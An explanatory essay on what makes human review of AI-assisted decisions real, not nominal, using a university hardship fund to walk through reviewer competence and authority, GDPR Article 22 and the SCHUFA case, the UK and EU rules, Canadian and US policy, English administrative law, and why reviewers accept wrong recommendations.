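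An officer's independence from the output is partly a matter of competence. An officer who sees the score of 0.31 first may notice mainly the evidence that supports it, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of epistemic access. But the remedy differs from the usual ones for competence, because the officer does not need more knowledge, only a chance to form a view before seeing the recommendation.

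Reviewers may pay more attention if they expect to explain their decisions. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, Sterz and colleagues suggest, they may let a wrong output stand because they cannot think of a good enough explanation. The fund could avoid this by asking for a short reason in every case, including those where the officer agrees with the output.

Competence and authority both seem necessary for a reviewer to correct errors reliably, but a reviewer can have both and still fail to do so. The common view that they determine whether oversight is real is therefore slightly too strong. The accounts are also mostly conceptual, drawing on earlier research and argument, and none measures whether reviewers who meet its conditions catch more mistakes.

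### Four officers and one wrong refusal

Suppose the system has again counted a loan instalment as income and recommended refusing a student who cannot pay the rent. The file could go to any of four officers, all of them attentive, well-meaning and willing to work. They differ only in competence and authority.

| | With authority | Without authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | Opens the statement, recognises the loan, overrides the refusal and records why. The student gets the money. | Recognises the loan, but knows that an override will count against them or that the manager will reverse it. Signs the refusal, and perhaps tells the student to appeal. |
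| Not competent | Could grant the money, but sees nothing wrong with the file. Signs the refusal, or overrides it on a hunch. | Sees nothing wrong and could not have changed the result anyway. Signs the refusal. |

Three of the four are nominal, and their letters to the student could be identical, but the university would need to treat them differently. The competent officer without authority already knows what is wrong with the system, so training would not help with this error, and the university could find out about it by asking. This officer may bear some moral responsibility for staying silent if there was someone safe to tell.

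The officer with authority but no competence is harder to assess, because hunches are sometimes right. Suppose two of the day's 12 recommended refusals are wrong. An officer who overrides half of the refusals at random will, on average, correct one of the two errors, a catch rate of 50 per cent, but will also grant money in five of the ten cases where refusal was right. A university that counted only overrides or caught errors might well rate this officer highly.

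Real officers fall somewhere between the cells. If we ignore lucky guesses, the catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer spots, multiplied by the share of those that the officer then overrides. If an officer spots 80 per cent but is willing to override only a quarter of them, the catch rate is 20 per cent. Training the officer to spot 90 per cent would raise the catch rate only to 22.5 per cent. If the manager stopped punishing overrides and the officer overrode three quarters of the errors spotted, the catch rate would reach 60 per cent without any training. For an officer who spots a quarter of the errors and overrides 80 per cent of those, training would help more. So a university should find out which share is low before it spends money on raising either.

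It can be difficult to tell whether a person lacks the authority to act or the nerve. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019. The alarm system, which did not use AI, sent the monitoring office the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was working unsupervised on his third day in the job. He phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, and could not reach him at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

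Chiodo and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, power and courage, among other causes. An employee in that position who believes they would lose their job for calling the fire brigade without permission lacks authority if the belief is correct. If it is mistaken, nobody has told them what they are allowed to do.

### How much can the reviewer's answer change?

Sometimes the design of the process makes review nominal, no matter who does it. Chiodo and colleagues describe this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points passes a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. In an AI-assisted decision, the reviewer is the oracle. A question to the reviewer is a "real query" if different answers can lead to different outputs. Stopping the process with no output does not count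 as a different output.

They distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as their example:

- In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The driver can follow the suggested route or ignore it. At the fund, the officer could send the refusal or hold it back, but could not turn it into a grant. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function: each application has one fixed output, and the officer decides only whether it comes out.
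- In an endpoint action, there is exactly one real query, and the answer is the output. The driver chooses among routes marked "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the officer chooses between grant and refusal. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
- In an involved interaction, there are several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says that they want to visit a sibling, answers questions about dates and luggage, and may end up on a train. The fund's system could ask whether the €900 is wages, then whether the parents still pay, and recalculate after each answer. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

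A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to a single choice at the end among 2²⁰ options, which is more than a million. This equivalence does not reflect human limits, because an officer could easily answer the twenty questions but nobody could choose from a list that long.

A more serious limitation is that a real query shows only that an answer could matter. All four officers in the table could have the same screen with the same two buttons, and their arrangement would count as an endpoint action. The classification can therefore show that a review is nominal by design, but not that it is real. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that it is easy to show that there is a human in the loop and much harder to show how much that human will have to do. A designer could also ask for real human judgement and then build a system that does not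 use it.

They nevertheless apply the classification to SCHUFA, a European court case in which a lender relied heavily on an agency's credit score. They call the lender's role trivial monitoring, even though it seemed to take an endpoint action, because a machine could easily have done the same. This stretches their definition, since the lender could have answered differently. But it is still useful to ask whether a machine could easily do what a reviewer does. If an officer refuses every application with a score below 0.5 and looks at nothing else, one line of code could replace them, and they correct no errors.

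Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least an endpoint action and ideally an involved interaction, in which the reviewer can notice problems earlier. They concede that the more the reviewer's answers steer the system, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards who or what caused a bad result, and they consider this unavoidable. That would make the tracing condition harder to meet. For a simple income calculation, the university could probably find the cause by running the application again with one answer changed, but it might never find it with a language model whose every question depends on the previous answer.

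### Nominal in which role?

Catching wrong recommendations is only one reason to put a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles, some more honourable than others. Applied to the hardship fund, they look like this:

| Role | What the officer does | What the officer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Changes recommendations that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | The ability to see the problem and change the result |
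| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down | The skill to decide without it |
| Justificatory | Gives the student reasons | Insight into how the system reached its recommendation |
| Dignitary | Treats the student as a person | Time to listen, and tact |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Power, information, judgement and time, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Shows that the university has done something about AI | To be there |
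| Friction | Slows the process down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have taken | To be there |
| Interface | Enters data and explains the results | Clear language |

The same person can do well in one role and badly in another. An officer who understands the software but has no override can still fill the justificatory role, because explaining a decision does not require the power to change it. But if a student is wrongly refused, that officer can explain the refusal well and still be unable to correct it. An officer who has only checked recommendations for three years may be unable to decide 40 cases alone on the morning the system fails.

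Even the corrective role involves several jobs. The officer needs the file to correct a single error, but someone needs figures for many files to correct a bias, because an officer who reads applications one at a time will not see that the system refuses students with children twice as often as others.

The presence of a human reviewer guarantees little, as Michigan's unemployment agency shows. Its system, MIDAS, accused some people of fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that 44 per cent were still wrong when a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review.

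Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, though they have no figures. They also describe how a person's stated role can hide the real one. A profession that wants to protect its jobs will usually argue that its members correct errors, and an organisation that wants someone to blame is unlikely to write that in the job description. Other researchers call a powerless person who takes the blame a "liability sponge".

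They therefore want legislators and regulators to specify which role a required human should play, or to require the organisations that build or use the systems to specify it. If "human oversight" in the hardship fund's impact assessment were replaced with "the officer explains refusals to students", readers would at least notice that nobody was responsible for catching wrong refusals.

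## What does the law count as real human involvement?

Data protection law places decisions made without meaningful human involvement under special rules that mostly do not apply to other decisions. The AI Act requires providers to design for human oversight and deployers to staff it. Administrative law, which is much older than either, is concerned with whether the official who held a power really exercised it. The hardship fund could satisfy one of these bodies of law and breach another.

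### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a French statute of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU turned this into a general right in 1995 and carried it into the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. A decision covered by the article is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. European regulators read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation must meet one of these exceptions before it starts making such decisions, whether or not anyone objects.

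If the university removed the officer from the hardship fund, it would probably need a law that authorised automated decisions, because a student who cannot pay the rent is hardly free to refuse consent. Applications that mention an illness would be harder still, because Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Most universities would rather keep the officer so that the article does not apply, but whether it applies depends largely on what "solely" means.

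In 2017 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than a token review. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarises this as a requirement that reviewers weigh up and interpret the recommendation, do not routinely apply it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it. A similar requirement applies after the decision, when someone uses their right to human intervention. The European guidance that the ICO quotes requires a reviewer with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, accordingly gives human review two legal roles: it determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a compliance task in its own right.

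The regulators' test for real oversight is already roughly whether reviewers have competence and authority. The guidance does not specify how much of either is enough or how an organisation would prove that its reviewers have them.

Regulators have an easier job when no one reviews the decisions. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform people. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. If Uber had had someone click "confirm" on each deactivation, the dispute would have been about what that person could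 see and change, which is much harder to establish years later.

### When the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023, in SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of an argument that software companies might also make, that they only score people and somebody else decides. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

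The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted. SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

The SCHUFA case was about credit, but a student could make the same argument against the hardship fund. If officers refuse nearly everyone who scores below 0.5, the system arguably made the decision when it produced the score of 0.31. Unlike SCHUFA, which ran its scoring for its own business, the fund's software company probably handles the data on the university's behalf, in which case the university would be responsible for the breach.

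It is less clear how "draws strongly" applies to an accurate system. Suppose one officer reads every file carefully and agrees with 98 per cent of the recommendations because 98 per cent are right, while another agrees with 98 per cent because they hardly read anything. A judge who had only the agreement rates could not tell the two officers apart, so the university would need evidence that the officer read the files, such as their notes on the documents.

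A later judgment, C-203/22 of 27 February 2025, concerns what the affected person may learn. As Rijo explains, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that something is a trade secret, it must submit that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. But this right to information about the system's logic is part of the rules on automated decisions. A student may therefore be entitled to a poorer explanation of the software if an officer properly reviewed their file than if nobody did.

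### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means software that evaluates a person from their data.
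- Article 22B restricts such decisions where they use sensitive data, for example about health. It also rules out one of the legal grounds for using personal data, called recognised legitimate interests.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for significant decisions of this kind. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
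- Article 22D allows a minister to specify, by regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve, cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

The UK's default is now the opposite of the EU's. Data protection law would not stop a British university from deciding hardship fund applications without an officer, provided the applications contained no sensitive data and the university gave students the four safeguards.

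Article 22D could matter a lot, because a minister could use it to make the test stricter or looser without a new Act. The same Act's provisions on the intelligence services show how loose a test can be. Under them, a decision does not count as automated if the process gives a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so an officer who signs forty letters without reading them would meet the test.

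For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft updated on 31 March, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
2. be able to influence the outcome
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
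5. take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

These requirements apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A person must review each decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what that person did. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO considers refusing a benefit a significant decision, and awarding a grade can be one.

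The ICO has also looked at recruitment, where software scores each candidate. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. But managers facing many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to read the low scorers' answers. In the ICO's case study, a manager trained to review every candidate only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button and other candidates in the same process got a proper review.

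This is a small problem for the hardship fund's timetable, which gave the officer three minutes for each recommended grant and 23 for each refusal. If three minutes allows only a glance, the grants may be solely automated, and the university would owe those students the Article 22C safeguards. That would be a small burden, since few people contest a grant, although a student who asked for €600 and received €200 might. Rushing the refusals, as the employers did, would be far worse.

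The criteria are not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Until the ICO finishes, organisations have only a statutory phrase and draft guidance to help them judge whether their reviewers count as real human involvement.

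### The gap, and the duty to inquire

Article 22C does not apply to the fund's decisions when the human review is real. If a careful officer misses a mistake, the student therefore has fewer specific rights than if the university had fully automated the decision. LOTI notes that other duties of transparency and human review under wider data protection law or public sector rules will often still apply, but these vary by service.

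Huq uses a case about schools to argue that English administrative law can fill part of the gap. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to make its grammar schools comprehensive. It had little time to select pupils for the coming school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Education Secretary considered the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the plan.

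The order was unlawful. Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without them. Lawyers now call the second requirement the Tameside duty to inquire.

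Huq proposes that where AI materially influences a decision, the inquiry should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. A public body would have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, and look harder the more it relied on the output. At the fund, the university could be in breach even if an officer read the student's letter attentively, because nobody had checked how the software treats loan instalments.

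The duty is limited. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), which Huq discusses, the court left the choice of inquiries mainly to the public body. A judge will step in only if no reasonable body could have thought it knew enough to decide. The university might therefore lose if it had run no test at all, but not merely because a larger test would have been sensible. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at stake. Huq answers that the existing standard can stay, because when an office relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability is so central to the decision that deciding without it is already irrational.

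Judges can make the duty stricter when they think the stakes justify it. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reports a recent case suggesting that the Home Secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions than lawyers had thought. Courts might not treat a decision about a hardship payment as strictly as one about detention.

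A case on a different duty also gives Huq's argument some support. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had used facial recognition software without trying to make sure it was free of racial or sex bias. The force pointed out that officers checked every match before acting, but the court did not accept that this satisfied the duty and observed that humans also make mistakes.

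Even if courts adopted Huq's view, students would get only part of what Article 22C offers. The duty to inquire gives the university a reason to test its system, but doesn't require it to tell the student that software was involved or to give them a hearing before the refusal. To enforce the duty, the student would have to apply for judicial review, normally within three months, even though they may not know the system exists.

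### What the Joint Committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report that Crick starts from, concludes that British law does not adequately protect people from harms caused by AI. It lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections once a system is in use. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement, and calls for clearer law and stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR.

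Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 findings. The main recommendation is an AI Bill with heavier duties for riskier systems and prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. The most useful proposal for the fund's students may be the one requiring anyone who deploys a system with significant effects on people to disclose that they use AI and explain what they use it for. This duty would also cover AI-assisted decisions, which Article 22C does not cover.

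The government had two months to respond. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, says the reply was due on 14 November and had not appeared. On 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to a different parliamentary committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That letter does not mention human review.

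### The AI Act: design the oversight, then staff it

Grading, admissions, exam monitoring and benefit eligibility are high-risk uses under the AI Act, whether or not a human reviews the output. Annex III also covers decisions to reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit.

The exception for narrow or preparatory tasks never applies to a system that profiles people. The hardship fund's software evaluates each student's finances, so the company probably could not rely on the exception.

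Article 14 is about design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
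- intervene in its operation or stop it

These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A screen that shows the fund's officer "0.31" and two buttons would meet the fourth requirement, that the officer can override the system, but fail the third, that the officer can interpret its output. The second, awareness of automation bias, is odd as a design requirement. A company can display a warning about the bias on every page, but whether the warning makes an officer rely less on the system is a psychological question. The Act has a stricter rule for certain kinds of biometric identification, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a result. That rule does not cover grades or benefits.

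Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The university must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The assessment must cover how they will carry out human oversight.

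The wording of Article 26 is very close to the data protection regulators' test, but it usefully adds support, which could include time. However, the Act sets no limit on the number of files per officer and no minimum catch rate. A university could give its officers a two-day course, write in the job description that they may override the system, and claim to comply while the officers sign forty letters in a morning. A regulator could reply that officers with nine minutes per file lack the necessary support, and it is not yet clear which side would win.

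Article 86 may be the most valuable provision for students. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a human made after a proper review, so it narrows the gap left by Article 22 of the GDPR.

The duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that education and access to essential services are among the fields affected. Older systems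 also get a grace period. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for those that public authorities use. A university that buys its software in 2026 could therefore have several years before Article 26 applies to the officer, but the GDPR applies throughout.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government introduced a simpler approach in 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or assist the officials who do, so a department cannot avoid the directive by arguing that a human was meaningfully involved. A questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, places each system on one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The higher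 levels also have stricter requirements for training and for explaining refusals.

The directive binds federal departments, not universities, but the hardship fund shows how the level determines whether a human reviewer is compulsory. If the fund corrects a wrong refusal within a week, the harm is probably reversible and short-term, which suggests Level II and no compulsory reviewer. If the student has lost their room by then, the harm is hard to reverse, which suggests Level III and a compulsory reviewer.

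The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a good score for mitigation reduces the impact score by 15 per cent. A system that scores 55 per cent, just inside Level III, could drop to Level II because of its safeguards, and the department would no longer need a human to make the decision. That may be sensible if the safeguards work, but a department could also remove the human with safeguards that exist mainly on paper.

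US federal agencies follow a White House policy of April 2025, which also requires them to list their AI uses. It calls AI high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. "Principal basis" resembles "draws strongly" in SCHUFA, and an official's signature alone does not take a use out of this category. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements in writing.

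| Rules | When they apply | Do they cover AI-assisted decisions? | What the reviewer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Only where the human part is a token, or others draw strongly on a score | Authority and competence to change the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, but most such decisions are allowed with safeguards | No, if human involvement is meaningful | The ICO's five draft criteria |
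| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, from December 2027 | Yes | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Canada's directive | Federal systems that make or assist administrative decisions | Yes | At Levels III and IV, power to make the final decision |
| US federal policy | Federal AI that is a principal basis for significant decisions | Yes | Training, and oversight suited to the use |

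The worst feature of Article 22 is that an organisation can escape its duties by showing that a human took part. The Canadian and American rules avoid this, but they do less for the person affected, who cannot normally sue a department simply for breaking an internal government policy.

### Five legal risks, and what they mean for the fund

Administrative law differs between countries, but lawyers in most of them would recognise the following reasons an AI-assisted decision can be unlawful. This section describes them as they stand in English law.

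Unlawful delegation happens when someone other than the holder of a power exercises it without permission. Suppose the fund's regulations give the decision to the head of student support "or an officer authorised by them". An officer who reads the file and decides is covered, but if the officer signs whatever the system recommends, a student can argue that the software made the decision without authorisation. Outside suppliers make it harder to establish who decided. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, written for councils, warns that responsibilities can blur when an authority processes data on third-party platforms. The university should check that the authorised person is actually making the decision.

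A public body fetters its discretion when it applies a policy so rigidly that it will not listen to anyone with something new to say. The fund could lawfully tell officers to refuse most students with an income above €800, but the policy becomes unlawful if the manager forbids exceptions or the software cannot record them. If the form has a box for parental income but no way to record that a student's parent stopped paying in March, the officer needs permission to ignore the box and decide from the student's letter. Authority matters most here, because even a competent officer without it would fetter the fund's discretion.

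English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but courts often require them where fairness demands it, and some legislation requires them too. A letter that only mentions the fund's criteria could therefore be unlawful as well as unhelpful. An automatically generated letter may be worse, because it can give plausible reasons that played no part in the officer's decision. The officer should write down, or at least check, the fact that decided the case. Browne Jacobson warns that an authority that cannot explain its key inputs may struggle to defend the decision.

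Discrimination can occur without being visible in any single decision. If the system counts childcare payments as spare income, it will refuse more parents, and because most single parents are women, the rule may discriminate indirectly on grounds of sex. After *Bridges*, the university could not defend itself merely by saying that a human checks each case. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) similarly criticises the British government, finding no adequate assessment of how far those tools discriminate. A public body's failure to collect data can itself be a ground of challenge, and *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the Tameside duty and the equality duty as possible routes.

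An appeal is not an effective remedy if the appeal officer sees only the score, or if the answer comes too late. The fund might give the officer the student's bank statement and the power to grant the money, but take six weeks to decide when the rent is due on Friday. Better reviewers reduce the number of appeals but don't shorten the wait for a decision. The university could set a deadline of a few days for appeals about rent and food, and lend the student the money until it decides.

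## Why do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

Even with the bank statement, enough time to read it and a manager who doesn't mind overrides, the hardship fund's officer may still sign the refusal that rests on the loan instalment. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several explanations, which predict different mistakes. Automation bias would lead the officer to accept wrong grants as readily as wrong refusals, while selective adherence would lead them to accept mainly refusals of students they already distrusted.

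Automation bias is the only one of these that the AI Act names, but experiments on public decisions give surprisingly mixed evidence for it.

### Automation bias

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation without taking account of information that contradicts it. Refusing the student despite a statement that identifies the €900 as a loan would be an error of commission. Much of the early evidence came from pilots in computerised cockpits. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make the bias worse, and having to answer to other people seems to reduce it.

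Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in the Dutch public sector in three experiments published in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

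The experiments show only that participants were no more likely to follow wrong advice from an algorithm than from an expert. They may still have followed wrong advice often, whatever its source. If people follow a wrong prediction equally often from either source, the teacher still loses the job, but this design finds no automation bias.

The EU's Joint Research Centre studied professionals who had to oversee a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had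 done. About a third of the professionals chose alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

The professionals followed the two AIs at about the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is good.

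But the generic AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who chose alone somewhat favoured women. With the generic AI, which favoured men, they discriminated against women and also against Italians. A weak influence on each choice was enough to reverse the overall pattern. So an officer at the hardship fund could override many recommendations and still pass on the system's bias.

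De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two literatures. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Identifying the loan instalment is a diagnostic task because the answer is in the bank statement, while predicting whether a student will drop out is a forecast. If the pattern holds, the same officer might trust the system's income figure too much and its drop-out prediction too little, although nobody seems to have tested this on a single group of reviewers.

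### Anchoring on a number already seen

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to give an estimate close to it, because they start from that number and adjust too little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews earlier research, notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

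A lecturer marking alone might give an essay 66. If the software proposes 58, the lecturer may look for weaknesses that would explain the lower mark, find a few and settle on 61. This would count as an override, even though the AI mark has cost the student five marks. A university could measure this effect by giving two groups of lecturers the same essays, with AI marks ten points apart. If the groups' average marks differed by four points, the lecturers would have moved by 40 per cent of the gap between the AI marks.

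Experiments like this with teachers are hard to find. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) examines a different question, how consistent human and AI marks are. Even if an instructor and a program agree closely when they mark separately, the instructor might still follow the program's worst mistakes after seeing its marks. For now, the belief that lecturers will move their marks towards an AI's depends on research in other occupations.

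Marking without AI is also flawed. The sociology paper cites evidence that teachers mark with bias and that marks differ before and after lunch. The same mechanism that leads markers to accept a bad AI mark could pull an erratic marker towards a fairer grade when the AI mark is sound.

### Selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible,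 but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

*Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, reports an experiment on professional beliefs rather than stereotypes. It gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, officers chose between two places to intercept the offender, and a mock AI recommended one. Interviews with other officers had established which location would fit police intuition. For the robbery, it was the one near the motorway.

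Officers rated recommendations that fitted their intuition as more trustworthy, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the AI by about 28 per cent, though this result was only just statistically significant.

In a study of police officers, AI recommendations that went against their intuition still scored between 4.7 and 5.0 on average, above the middle of the scale. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a summary from a research project on algorithms in the police, therefore overstates the result when it reports that officers trusted the AI only when it confirmed what they already thought. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether officers who stuck to their intuition were stubborn or right.

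In the Joint Research Centre's study, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched their preferences. But in their regressions, personal preferences had about the same influence on choices with either AI as without one. People's prejudices clearly affected their choices, though it is less clear that the AI strengthened that effect.

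Later work therefore supports a mild version of selective adherence. This would be hard to notice at the hardship fund, because an officer who overrides refusals for students who write well and accepts them for students who don't could still have an ordinary override rate.

### Losing attention when errors are rare

Suppose the fund's system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A warning sign, such as a large round deposit, appears in 90 per cent of the wrong cases and 10 per cent of the right ones. When the officer sees the sign, the probability that the recommendation is wrong is

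(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About one check in three finds an error, so checking feels worthwhile. Now suppose the company improves the software and only 0.5 per cent of recommendations are wrong. The same sign now leads to an error in only about one check in 23. An officer who gradually stops checking has correctly learned that checks rarely find anything. But the system still produces 50 wrong recommendations a year, and the officer will now miss most of them.

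Tiredness also makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and periodically ask for permission to continue. After enough harmless requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people do not easily switch to slower, more careful thinking halfway through a task, even though the officer's thirty-seventh file may require it.

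Some errors give the reviewer no sign that anything is wrong, as when a drafted assessment omits the eviction letter. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes one cause of such omissions. A system whose instructions concern something else may leave out a hazard it would otherwise report.

### Losing skill through disuse

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but people keep their skill by doing routine work. As the automation improves, operators get less practice and are less prepared when they have to take over.

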